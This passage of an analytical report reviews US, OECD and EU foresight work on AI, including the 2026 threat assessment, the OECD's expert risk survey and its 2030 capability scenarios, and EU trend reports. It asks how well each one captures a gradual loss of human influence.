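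Pillar is persuasive about the published editions. They contain no recommendations, and the 2040 edition includes points that most governments, from Beijing to Brussels, would dislike. But his argument doesn't establish that the unpublished draft was neutral. A report without recommendations can still be biased, because its authors decide which developments count as problems and how much space each gets. Horowitz and Tetlock's objection also applies to the claim about pandemics, because a team that lists dozens of possibilities every four years without assigning probabilities will be right about some of them.

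The timing of the series made it vulnerable. Staff had to do most of the work under one president so that the next could have the report in his first months. The schedule made sense because a new administration needs such a report most and has little time to commission one, but it also meant that a new president received a view of the future prepared under his predecessor. The arrangement worked in 2021, when the Biden administration released an edition that staff must have written largely during Donald Trump's first term and that included a chapter on the environment. It depended on each administration accepting that the staff worked for neither president.

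The Global Trends series will be hard to revive. A future president would have to recruit a new team and wait for it to gather evidence, and by the time the report was ready, the administration would have settled much of its strategy. Publishing the abandoned draft would be quicker, but its evidence becomes more outdated every year.

### The 2026 threat assessment

The National Intelligence Council still exists, and all seven editions of Global Trends are still online, some of them on an archived government site. The intelligence community still publishes its annual threat assessment, which mainly covers current and near-term dangers.

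AI is much more prominent in the March 2026 assessment than in the 2024 and 2025 ones, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The intelligence agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and say it affects many other threats. They report that armies have used it in recent conflicts to choose targets and speed up decisions, and they name China as the most capable competitor. They also warn that developers must engineer autonomous systems carefully before anyone deploys them widely. At a Senate hearing on the day the assessment was released, Gabbard described an August 2025 extortion campaign that used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions.

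AI has become more important in US intelligence reporting, but its coverage of AI has narrowed to war, cybercrime and competition with China. The 2024 assessment warned that governments were likely to use generative AI to repress people beyond their own borders. Defense One found no meaningful discussion of election interference, disinformation or the advance of autocracy in the 2026 version. These are among the few topics in a threat assessment that closely concern people's political influence.

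The threat assessment format would exclude most gradual change anyway. Analysts who write about threats look for somebody who intends harm or something that could go badly wrong soon. A fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or a city that can no longer change its own housing criteria, fits neither description. *Global Trends* at least had a chapter that could have covered such changes. The 2026 assessment does mention that China is promoting large-scale use of AI at home and abroad, which could lead to slow but important changes in who depends on whom. However, it treats this as a contest that the United States might lose, and does not discuss how widespread use would affect people in whichever country wins.

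### Answers to the five questions

1. Does slow change distinguish one scenario from another? Yes, but the change has little to do with AI. A World Adrift is a future of gradual political decay, and Renaissance of Democracies depends on a gradual recovery of trust. Removing AI from any of the five would leave roughly the same world. The Islands scenario of 2017 came closer to treating automation as something that could alter a country's course.

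2. Does the report explain cause and effect? For the gap between people and governments it does, step by step and with data. It also gives a good explanation of why ageing countries will automate sooner. The political effects of AI mostly appear as separate warnings about privacy, deepfakes and the power of technology companies, without much about how one thing leads to another.

3. Do changes in one domain drive changes in another? More than in either set of UK scenarios. Slow growth reduces trust, distrust strengthens group loyalties, and divided societies find it harder to pay for the things that would restore growth. Some links slow the decline, as when protests force governments to become more accountable. The council didn't connect automation to this chain, even though lost jobs and lower tax revenue would fit into it easily.

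4. Can people lose influence without an attack, an accident or a disobedient AI? Only in parts of the report. Cheap surveillance strengthens authoritarian rulers, and companies take over some functions of government. In the main story, though, people become more powerful and governments fail to keep up with them.

5. Does the report name signs to watch? The scenarios have no indicators, but the chapters on society and the state contain several measures that an official could follow for years, including the trust gap, satisfaction with democracy and the share of people living in declining democracies. The Strategic Futures Group would have been the obvious team to update them every four years, and ODNI has not said who will do it instead.

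## The OECD's expert survey of 2024 and capability scenarios of 2026

The OECD has run two very different foresight exercises on AI. For the first, a large group of experts scored more than a hundred possible benefits, risks and policies, and the OECD published the top thirty in November 2024. This exercise includes many slow changes, but only as items on a list. For the second, published in February 2026, a small team wrote precise scenarios of how capable AI might be by 2030. The scenarios barely mention people, and the team left the effects on society for others to work out.

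### How the experts' list became a top ten

The survey was an early task of the Expert Group on AI Futures, which the OECD announced in July 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery chaired the group. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), the group would assess AI's possible benefits and risks so that policymakers could act early enough to shape them.

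OECD staff drew up a list from research and earlier discussions, and the expert group's members commented on it. The survey began in August 2023 with 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability, and the OECD (2024) described both scales in its summary of the group's second meeting. Importance combined the size of an impact with its probability. A 2 meant a marginal issue for governments, and a 10 meant the most important issue of all. Actionability measured how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years, given the political will.

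That assumption makes slow problems look easier than they are. In A World Adrift, one of the US scenarios for 2040, governments have years to respond but lack the political will.

The OECD then plotted the two scores against each other. It called items that scored high on both "policy opportunities" and said that important items that looked hard to act on needed "heightened attention". It also calculated how much the members disagreed about each item.

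For a first sketch of good and bad futures, staff kept only items in the top fifth for importance and the top half of the scale for actionability. Some members warned that readers might take a low actionability score to mean that an item was unimportant, when it meant that the item was difficult. By June 2024 the OECD described its upcoming report as a list of the ten most important items of each kind, so importance seems to have decided the final ranking.

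The list had also shrunk to 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD's (2024) summary of the fifth meeting, presumably because staff had merged some items. Selecting ten of each kind kept nearly half of the 21 benefits, but only about a quarter of the risks and 15% of the policy options. The group had a little over 65 members by then, so the ranking reflects the opinions of several dozen people at most.

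The members criticised the survey for asking a lot about impact and little about speed, although a gradual change leaves more capacity to respond than a sudden one of the same size. Davidson makes the same point against the gradual disempowerment argument. Some members also thought that people favour what they already know, which might explain why AI safety scored well, since it is fairly easy to grasp. A survey with that bias would underrate changes that nobody has lived through yet.

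### Most of the ten risks are slow

The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) presents the survey results. A companion article, *AI's potential futures*, lists the ten risks. The right-hand column below shows whether the harm from each would arrive as an event or build up gradually.

| Risk | Event or slow change? |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated cyberattacks | Event |
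| Manipulation and disinformation | Both: a fake video appears in a day, but trust erodes over years |
| Races between companies or countries that put speed before safety | Slow change in incentives |
| AI systems with objectives that don't match what people want | Both: biased hiring accumulates, a catastrophic action would not |
| Excessive concentration of power | Slow change |
| Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Event |
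| Invasive surveillance | Slow change |
| Governments unable to keep up with technology | Slow change |
| Opaque systems that nobody can hold to account | Slow change |
| Greater inequality | Slow change |

Only two of the ten items on the list are plainly events. This is surprisingly few, given that experts began scoring the list three months before the Bletchley Park summit, when much of the public discussion was about weapons and rogue machines.

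The risk that governments can't keep up is potentially the most serious, because a state that falls behind will handle the other nine risks badly too. DataGuidance's *OECD publishes report on future AI risks, benefits, and policy*, a legal news summary, describes it more broadly as "inadequate governance mechanisms and institutions", which would include a regulator that has up-to-date rules but no staff competent to enforce them.

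The OECD describes a path to concentrated power in which a few companies in a few countries control the computing power needed for the most advanced AI systems, and everyone else comes to depend on them. Some experts argue that these companies could turn their market position into political power, which could lead to mass surveillance and authoritarian rule. This path is close to the version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson finds convincing.

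Job losses are missing from the ten risks. In its concept note for the group, the OECD (2023) had named job displacement among the potential risks that experts raise. The published lists include better job quality as a benefit, and the OECD mentions displacement under a policy priority about preparing the workforce. It adds there that policymakers could benefit from more thinking about long-term scenarios in which very advanced AI fundamentally changes wages and employment. The risk of inequality may cover part of this, but an official who reads only the list of risks could miss job losses altogether.

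### What happened to the loss of human influence

The ten risks do not include people in general gradually losing their say. Surveillance and concentrated power cover parts of this idea, but both have a beneficiary who could be identified and restrained, while the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without one.

The sketch of good and bad futures from September 2023 has a similar gap. Staff listed six features of desirable futures and six of undesirable ones, and most of them are opposites, such as widely shared benefits and benefits that go to a select few. The desirable column ends with an empowered public and strong democratic oversight, but the undesirable column doesn't mention a disempowered public. The final list of benefits also includes empowered citizens and more accountable institutions. The OECD evidently thought AI could increase people's influence, and apparently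 gave less thought to whether AI could reduce it while everything else went well.

The ten risks alone don't show whether the experts rated this possibility low or were never asked to rate it. The group disagreed about a related question, whether people could lose control of advanced AI. In June 2024 its chairs suggested explaining both sides to policymakers instead of trying to settle the debate.

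Disagreement can lower an item's ranking even if many people consider it urgent. Suppose the OECD ranked items by their average score. If all members gave fraud a 7, and half gave loss of influence a 10 while the other half gave it a 2, loss of influence would average 6 and rank below fraud, even though half the group considered it extremely important. The OECD calculated the spread of scores to catch cases like this, but a top-ten list doesn't show the spread.

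The harm may also be hard to see. One expert objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because AI's effects become invisible as it spreads through society. Others replied that radiation is invisible too. However, nobody has built an instrument that detects lost influence the way a Geiger counter detects radiation.

A more recent expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked for probabilities. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Examples of catastrophic harm were over a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. These probabilities are easier to check later than importance scores. But a country's citizens might stop mattering to its institutions without deaths or financial losses on that scale.

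### Technology first, society later

The expert group met on the day the 2024 report came out to discuss what to do next. Its members agreed that their strength was in scenarios, and the OECD (2025) recorded two kinds they could write. The first would define what AI might be able to do in future. The second would explore AI's impact on particular sectors and groups, such as health care, education or children, and could build on the first. One expert argued that the group had to understand the technology before it could predict effects. Another wanted the scenarios to include changes in society, even strange ones such as people mostly dealing with each other through bots.

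*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) reviews the evidence on AI progress up to October 2025 and describes four capability scenarios. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues interviewed nine experts, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, all chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. None was chosen to discuss labour markets or parliaments, so the omission of society began with the choice of interviewees. The expert group then reviewed the drafts.

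### Four scenarios and nine scores

The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves after 2025.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, current methods reach their limits or investment dries up, and the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025. They can do some tasks that take people hours, but they need detailed instructions and still produce false information. The historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose sharply from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

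In the Progress Slows scenario, AI continues to improve, but the easiest improvements have already been made, as happened with antibiotics after the 1960s. AI becomes a useful assistant that can handle well-defined tasks equivalent to hours or days of human work.

In the Progress Continues scenario, the five years to 2030 bring as much change as the previous five. In digital environments, AI handles many professional projects that take people about a month, though it still learns less flexibly than they do.

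In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive tasks, partly because it helps develop its successors. Robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

To make these descriptions comparable, Hobbs and colleagues score each one on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which rate nine abilities from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning roughly human level. The idea apparently goes back some years, since the OECD (2023) mentioned, in its notes on an earlier workshop, a project to compare AI with human cognitive abilities. The OECD released a trial version of the indicators in mid-2025.

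| Ability | Late 2024, and Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
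| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and because they are whole numbers, they don't show small changes. In Progress Slows, for example, memory improves but not by enough to gain a point. The starting scores describe the AI of late 2024, although the scenarios treat them as the level of 2025.

The four main scenarios assume that AI abilities keep improving at their current relative rates, and each has two variants that relax this assumption. Progress could stall while AI gets better at narrow problems (AI as a Narrow Tool) or at keeping track of its own work (Simple AI Agents). It could slow while robots learn to cope with changing surroundings (Simple Robots), or while AI stays poor at dealing with groups of people (Socially-Limited AI). Progress Continues has a variant with weak memory (Forgetful AI) and one with little physical ability (Digital-Only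 AI). The variants of Progress Accelerates are artificial general intelligence, which scores 5 on every ability, and superintelligence, which exceeds human level in everything except the two physical abilities.

These variants resemble the "mediocre futures" that a member of the expert group asked for in 2024, in which a few abilities advance dramatically and others don't. The member thought such futures would make it easier to see which change causes which effect, and the variants would be well suited to that. For example, Simple Robots would threaten different jobs from Digital-Only AI, and an AI that can't manage a conversation among five people is unlikely to replace a committee chair. But Hobbs and colleagues describe only the abilities, so readers have to work out these consequences themselves.

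### What the extrapolations assume

Hobbs and colleagues also illustrate each scenario with METR's measure of task length, the time a human expert would need. In software engineering, task length had been doubling about every seven months, and the best systems had reached 137 minutes. Elsewhere, the paper gives 217 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. This is probably a miswriting of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, and the projections fit the smaller figure.

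From October 2025 to mid-2030 is about 56 months. At one doubling every seven months, that allows eight doublings, which multiply the starting length by 2⁸, or 256. The other scenarios change the pace. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so n doublings take 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months. That allows about 4.7 doublings in 56 months.

| Scenario | Rule | Doublings by mid-2030 | Software tasks |
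|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 1 | About 4.5 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 4.7 | About 58 hours |
| Continues | One doubling every seven months | 8 | About 585 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 15 | Too long to measure usefully |

The paper's units are misleading here because they count all 24 hours of a day as working time. Hobbs and colleagues report the third figure as 24 days, but a full-time employee would need more than three months for those 585 hours of work. The top of their scale, a "month" of 43,830 minutes, would take the same person about eighteen weeks. The task lengths in the more ambitious scenarios are therefore considerably longer than they sound.

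The fastest curve also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, so the curve rises without limit before the end of 2031. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% is fairly arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30%, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

Extrapolation is even riskier for other kinds of work. AI could operate a computer by sight for only about two minutes at a time, but that length was doubling about every four months, and in the Progress Continues scenario it exceeds a month by 2030. The length for self-driving, which doubled only every 20 months, reaches a day. Hobbs and colleagues rightly treat these curves as one input among several.

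### Progress Stalls and what METR measured next

The UK government cites a METR figure for February 2026, the month the OECD published its scenarios, that AI could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours. The OECD's lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, allows for about four and a half hours in 2030, so it was already out of date for software when it appeared.

The gap is large even for the faster scenarios. Going from 137 minutes to 12 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which at the usual pace would have taken until early 2027. Progress Accelerates would have reached 12 hours only about a month earlier. AI's measured performance on these tasks therefore rose faster than all four scenarios projected for the first few months. That is a short period, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so this doesn't prove that the fastest scenario is right.

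Progress Slows ends at about 58 hours, less than five times the figure for February 2026. Reaching that level in mid-2030 would take only 2.3 more doublings in 52 months, or one every 23 months. A department that picks this scenario as its cautious middle case is therefore assuming that progress slows to less than a third of its earlier pace.

A stall remains possible, but it would have to start from a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau. Departments could keep the scenario by replacing its description of 2025 systems with one of late-2026 systems, including the mathematics that AI has since done. The low figure may still be a fair guide to messier work, since OpenAI's agents were completing just under half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

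### Why there are no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they consider the uncertainty too great, and their experts had little confidence in their own predictions. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

The executive summary reasonably presents all four scenarios as plausible, but it omits that the experts expected levels of performance that matched the two middle ones. That finding is in a short chapter near the end, and it would be useful to a planner with time for only two scenarios.

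In 2024 the OECD's foresight unit had also worked with the forecasting company Hypermind on what the OECD called an experiment to estimate the probability of the benefits and risks that the expert group had identified. The unit planned to compare the experts' answers with those of people who have a good record in forecasting but may know little about AI. Doing the same for the four scenarios would have produced rough probabilities, and the difference between the two groups' answers would have shown how rough they were.

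### A baseline without a society

The OECD presents the scenarios as a baseline for analysing developments and their potential impacts. There is a good argument for providing only a baseline. The best AI systems are much the same everywhere, but their effects depend on each country's labour laws, schools and welfare system. An education ministry in Chile and a labour ministry in Norway could both start from the Progress Continues scenario and predict very different effects. If each ministry also made its own assumptions about AI capabilities, nobody could tell whether their conclusions differed because of the country or because of the AI.

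It also keeps the most political questions out of the paper, which matters a lot for an organisation that has to satisfy dozens of governments. Experts who disagree about whether job losses will be temporary can still agree on what a score of 4 for problem solving means.

The danger is that officials stop at the baseline. If AI never improved after 2025, one country's tax office could still spend the next five years handing routine assessments to it, letting experienced staff retire, and rewriting procedures around the software, while another country's tax office did not use it. By 2030 taxpayers in the first country may find it much harder to get a decision changed, but both countries would be in the Progress Stalls scenario and score the same on all nine indicators. Hobbs and colleagues mention in one sentence that adoption continues in that scenario, but its name suggests to a busy reader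 that nothing much happens.

Two of the UK's scenarios for 2030, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same AI but very different labour markets, which shows how much scenarios leave out when they cover only AI capabilities.

The paper treats society as an influence on technology. Low returns could deter investors, public caution could slow development, and disputes over water and electricity could delay data centres. Hobbs and colleagues also allow for technical progress that outpaces institutions and loses public acceptance. But the scenarios do not describe what AI does to the voters, workers and regulators who could affect its progress.

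The paper comes closest to discussing the loss of human influence when it describes what people still do. Read in order, its four scenarios show people gradually withdrawing from decisions. In Progress Stalls, AI needs detailed instructions and people review its work. In Progress Slows, people define the tasks and check important decisions. In Progress Continues, they set general directions and limits. In Progress Accelerates, AI pursues broad strategic goals and revises them when circumstances change.

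Hobbs and colleagues present this as a measure of what AI can do, although their own experts noted that the amount of human involvement is partly a design choice. A government could require a person to approve every benefit decision even if AI were very capable, and a careless company could remove its reviewers even if AI were mediocre. Tying human involvement so closely to capability makes a choice look like a technical result, which officials are less likely to question. The paper could have avoided this and kept its focus on capability by adding a line to each scenario on how much human involvement would be technically necessary and how much people might choose to keep.

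The sector scenarios that the expert group proposed in 2024 would be the proper remedy, but the paper's conclusions don't mention them and only advise policymakers to consider the full range of trajectories.

### Who has used the two exercises

The capability scenarios are best known for their use in the International AI Safety Report 2026, the second edition of a scientific assessment that Bengio leads and that grew out of the Bletchley Park summit. The OECD states that its paper "contributed empirical foresight to the safety assessment". A draft of the first edition, which Bengio presented to the expert group in November 2024, found that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. The four scenarios are useful to the report because they assume different speeds, so readers can see which disagreements depend on how fast AI advances.

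The OECD's statement doesn't identify which findings relied on the scenarios. The two projects also overlap, since Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio and thank five people from the Safety Report's writing team for their input. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes finding the same range of futures in both documents weaker evidence than if two independent groups had agreed.

There is little evidence that national governments have used this work. Nine delegations contributed to the 2026 paper, including those of Brazil, India, Spain and the UK, so officials in those countries at least knew of it. Earlier scenarios by the expert group were a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on the governance of AI. Neither example shows that a government changed a policy as a result.

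The expert group's work has had a clearer effect inside the OECD. After members suggested studying risk thresholds, which are levels of danger or computing power above which stricter rules apply, the OECD surveyed 166 experts and received 45 responses to a public consultation. Participants largely agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also observed that thresholds suit dangers that rise steeply beyond some point, as with speed limits, and may not suit others. Most slow changes have no such point. For example, no particular percentage of automated decisions marks the moment when citizens lose control of a public service. Research on thresholds will therefore mainly help with the two events on the list of ten.

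### Answers to the five questions

1. Does slow change distinguish one scenario from another? The survey has no scenarios, but slow changes make up most of its top ten risks. In the 2026 paper, the only gradual change that separates the futures is in the technology. If Hobbs and colleagues had deleted the sentence about continuing adoption, Progress Stalls would be the same scenario.

2. Does the report explain cause and effect? The OECD explains a few of its ten risks in steps, most clearly how market power could become political power. Hobbs and colleagues explain AI progress better than any of the UK or US reports, with arguments for and against each scenario. They don't attempt the same for society.

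3. Do changes in one domain drive changes in another? A ranked list naturally keeps its items apart, though the OECD notes that opaque systems can make many of the other risks worse. In the capability scenarios, economic disappointment slows investment and therefore AI, which is a stabilising link. No link leads from AI back to work, tax revenue or politics.

4. Can people lose influence without an attack, an accident or a disobedient AI? In the 2024 exercise they can, through companies that gain political power and states that watch everyone, but somebody always benefits. The 2026 scenarios show people doing less and less while the systems work as intended, and treat this as performance.

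5. Does the report name signs to watch? For technology, the nine indicators and the task lengths are the most usable signs in any of these reports, and METR's figures have already shown that one scenario needs revising. For society there is nothing similar. Members of the expert group did suggest using the OECD's online observatory, which tracks AI incidents, investment and policies, for early indicators of new trends. Incidents are easy to count there because somebody reports them. A tax office that can no longer overrule its software would generate no report, so the OECD would have to go and ask.

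## The European Union's foresight reports

The EU's two latest general foresight reports describe long-term trends rather than scenarios. These trends include ageing, democratic decline and dependence on American technology, and the reports discuss what the EU could do about them. Slow change is therefore the main subject of both reports, which isn't true of the UK's scenarios. AI gets much less attention, and the reports seldom explain how it would speed up or slow down the other trends.

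### Who does the work

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a Strategic Foresight Report most years. According to its *Strategic foresight* page, the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport is politically responsible for this work. The Secretariat-General coordinates it, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provides the methods. The Centre's *What is strategic foresight?* lists several of these, including a simulation tool that lets people try out different paths into the future.

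The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) is an informal network of nine EU institutions and bodies, including the Commission, the Parliament and the Court of Auditors. Its members scan for early signs of change, meet at a yearly conference and publish a Global Trends report before each five-year political cycle. The Parliament's research service writes short summaries of both series.

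Each member state also names a "Minister for the Future", and these ministers meet informally at least once a year. Senior officials meet at least twice a year to prepare the ministers' discussions and follow up on them.

### The Commission's yearly reports

Damen (2025), writing for the Parliament's research service in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, notes that the Commission has published a foresight report every year since 2020 except 2024, when Europe held elections. He adds that the reports are meant to examine both the future and the EU's current priorities. These purposes can conflict, because an institution that has just announced its priorities has little reason to publish a scenario in which they turn out to be wrong.

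The method changes from one report to the next. The European Commission's *Strategic Foresight Reports* page describes the Joint Research Centre's studies behind them.

| Report | Subject | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Resilience after Covid-19 | Lessons from the pandemic in four areas |
| 2021 | The EU's capacity and freedom to act | Scenarios for 2040 and a Delphi exercise |
| 2022 | The green and digital transitions | Backcasting from the EU's climate goals, with over 200 participants |
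| 2023 | Sustainability and wellbeing | Four scenarios for a climate-neutral EU in 2050 |
| 2025 | Resilience again | Trends, recent strategies and consultations |

The Joint Research Centre's scenarios for 2040 are about the EU's global standing and its "open strategic autonomy", which roughly means being able to act independently while continuing to trade. The pandemic had made this seem urgent because lockdowns disrupted medical supplies. Given this focus, an official could use the scenarios to test a policy on chips or medicines, but they are less suitable for testing one on automated welfare decisions.

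No EU institution appears to have published an official set of scenarios devoted to AI. The European Commission's examples of foresight projects run by its departments cover emerging environmental issues, the effects of new technologies on internal security, and the role of fishers in society up to 2050, but include no similar project on office workers.

### Ten trends to 2040

ESPAS published its latest Global Trends report, *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024), in April 2024, shortly before the European elections. Its *Global Trends Reports* page lists three earlier reports, from 2012, 2015 and 2019. The 2024 report draws on published research, discussions among the nine bodies, the network's conferences and contributions from its younger staff. Noonan, Drozd and colleagues chose ten topics for their relevance to the EU and added examples from horizon scanning.

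No institution has to act on the report, and it doesn't represent the official views of any of the nine bodies. A politician would probably find it harder to cancel than the US Global Trends series, which one office controlled.

Noonan and colleagues don't mention AI by name in the executive summary, although ChatGPT had been available for well over a year. They write about technologies in general, which people are adopting faster and which increasingly combine. These technologies bring new ways of working and delivering services, but also job losses and an urgent need for new skills. They also write that technology is "playing a greater role in how democracies function", which is too vague for an official to act on because it could mean anything from online petitions to forged videos.

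The reports are more specific about inequality. Gaps within member states appear to be growing and social tensions are intensifying. This feeds political polarisation, which can weaken democracy. Job losses caused by technology would fit at the start of this chain, but the summary lists them under a different trend and doesn't connect the two.

The lack of a connection is disappointing because links between sectors were supposed to be a strength of the report. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) identified them as one of two main themes, along with fragmentation. Noonan and colleagues use the pandemic to show why such links matter. Experts had become better at analysing wars and financial weaknesses, and then a health crisis changed trade and working life. The example is good, but it begins with a shock, and a slow change is harder to trace from one sector to another.

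The last chapter uses the trends to raise questions for the EU's incoming leaders, without recommending answers. These include how much economic risk to accept in return for technological sovereignty, and whether social protection could help reduce anti-democratic tendencies. If welfare payments keep people attached to democracy while their jobs disappear, a government has a way to respond before trust collapses. Jedlička found that the gradual disempowerment argument lacks effects like this, which might slow a decline.

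Even with better links, a trend report usually gives each trend one main direction, so readers see one future with many problems. Noonan and colleagues mention democratic backsliding and the spread of participatory democracy, and both could continue for years. In a scenario exercise, the team could have described one future in which backsliding prevailed and another in which participatory democracy did, then worked out what made the difference.

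### Resilience without scenarios

The European Commission published its *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* on 9 September 2025 and describes it as transitional. The Commission drew on its own recent strategies, reports by Enrico Letta, Mario Draghi and Sauli Niinistö, and a public call for evidence, and consulted ESPAS, EU agencies, think tanks and the member states. It promised to use the full range of foresight methods from 2026.

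The Commission's main idea is "resilience 2.0", meaning that the EU should prepare for change instead of reacting to each crisis. The Commission wants the Union in 2040 to be secure and democratic and to look after people's wellbeing. It then turns to four challenges and eight areas for action, without backcasting from this vision.

The report also says officials should stress-test EU policies consistently. It says AI requires "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes", but it doesn't describe any scenarios to test policies against.

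AI appears mainly under technology, one of the four challenges. The Commission considers it relevant to every area of human activity and expects benefits for science, health care, industry and energy. It also warns that AI gives more people access to knowledge and capabilities, such as advanced bioweapons, that only governments and experts used to have. Its source for this warning is an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic.

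The report recommends assessing the risks of misuse, malfunction and misalignment in the most advanced models. It lists superintelligence as a controversial technology, along with human augmentation, advanced ocean exploration and reflecting sunlight back into space. It discusses gradual societal changes mostly in other sections, and AI's role in them varies a lot.

### Work and taxes

The European Commission expects AI to cause "profound shifts" in the labour market, but doesn't say which jobs it threatens, how quickly, or what would happen to people who lost them. It cites one source on the disruption, an essay by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. When it recommends preparing for upheaval, it lists several causes, including geopolitics, the green transition, technology and ageing.

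The Commission explains ageing much better. The EU will have 17 million fewer people of working age in 2040 than in 2023, which will strain public budgets and make it harder to raise enough money by taxing labour. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar fall in revenue from wage taxes, but they attribute it to AI. The Commission has described half of their mechanism with a different cause, and it doesn't consider what would happen if ageing and AI reduced this revenue together.

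Combining the two would matter because automation can relieve a shortage of workers but leave the state with less tax revenue. Suppose twelve claims handlers at an insurer in Slovenia retire, and the company replaces them with an AI service from an American supplier. Customers still get their money on time, but the state no longer collects tax on twelve salaries, and some of the money that paid them now leaves the country.

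The Commission recommends continuing to shift taxation from labour to activities that harm others, such as pollution. This would make the budget less vulnerable to a fall in wages, whatever the cause. However, a pollution tax raises less money as it reduces pollution. The Commission says the change must leave governments with sustainable revenues, but if AI also reduced wages, governments would need something larger to tax. Profits and capital are the obvious candidates, but the Commission doesn't discuss taxing either as a response to AI.

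### Trust and democracy

AI's causal role is clearest in the report's account of democracy. According to the European Commission, people increasingly get their opinions from personalised sources selected by algorithms. These algorithms favour divisive content, which deepens ideological divisions and leaves people with fewer shared facts. Deepfakes and fake news can then reduce trust, influence elections and weaken governments.

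Much of this happens while the technology works as its owners intended. In a box about possible developments, the Commission describes companies combining AI with data from wearable devices that record signals from the nervous system. A system that could detect how a voter felt about each message could gradually steer whole societies without any forged content. The Commission proposes a debate on extending privacy rights to data from these devices.

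The same chapter reports that about 42% of young Europeans rely mainly on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube for news. Yet 59% of people aged 15 to 24 tend to trust the EU, compared with 52% of all Europeans, and the overall figure is the highest since 2007. If personalised feeds steadily destroyed trust in institutions, one might expect young people to trust the EU less than others do, and overall trust to be falling. Young people differ from their parents in many other ways, and the feeds may do more harm to trust in fellow citizens or national politicians than to trust in the EU. But the Commission presents the figures as good news and doesn't discuss how they fit its explanation.

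The Commission also notes that healthy democracies can correct their own mistakes, but that re-establishing democracy is hard even after voters elect a government that promises to do so. It is referring to damage done by politicians who undermine courts and the media, but taking decisions back from AI could be just as hard.

### Skills, wellbeing and foreign technology

The European Commission treats skills mainly as something workers lack. It recommends large retraining programmes, AI literacy and schooling that prepares people for several career changes. It doesn't consider that people might lose skills by using AI, as workers do in the UK's Augmented Growth scenario.

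The Commission also worries about isolation, loneliness and an "extreme increase" in young people's mental health problems. It attributes the increase partly to social media but doesn't list AI as a cause. It also doesn't mention AI companions, which change young people's lives in two of the UK's 2026 scenarios.

Dependence on foreign technology gets more attention. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control about 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure. Digital services often become more useful as more people join, so large suppliers tend to grow and newcomers struggle. The Commission lists the dangers as data leaks, service interruptions, espionage and economic coercion. All four are events that could be dated to a particular day, although the dependence builds up over years.

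A better passage comes later, in the recommendations, where the Commission writes that, to embed its values, the EU must be able to influence how technology systems are built and "what goals they optimise for". This is close to the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* of whether people can still change a system's objectives. A country could fail that test even if its AI were cheap, secure and reliable.

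But the influence the Commission wants to protect is mostly the EU's. It repeatedly discusses the EU's agency, autonomy and capacity to act. Suppose a European company replaced an American one as the supplier of software that assesses disability claims in ten countries. The EU would be more independent and might gain some jobs, but a claimant who couldn't get a wrong decision reversed would be no better off.

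The Commission suggests public-private partnerships for AI in public services and health but gives no conditions for leaving them. It does object that a few technology companies already influence research agendas and policy direction, and that a few "tech billionaires" increasingly influence politics. These concerns are about citizens' influence, and they would apply to European billionaires too.

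### The report for 2026

The 2026 report, on the EU's long-term role in the world, was supposed to be the first to use the full set of methods, including alternative scenarios. The Commission asked for evidence between 11 December 2025 and 22 January 2026, according to *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, an entry in Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU legislation. At the start of December 2026, the Commission's foresight page still listed the 2025 report as the latest.

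The new subject suits the Commission's interest in autonomy, and scenarios would be an improvement. But the planned analysis is about geopolitics, so AI will probably appear as something that powers compete over. The reflection on AI scenarios that the Commission called urgent in September 2025 would need a separate project.

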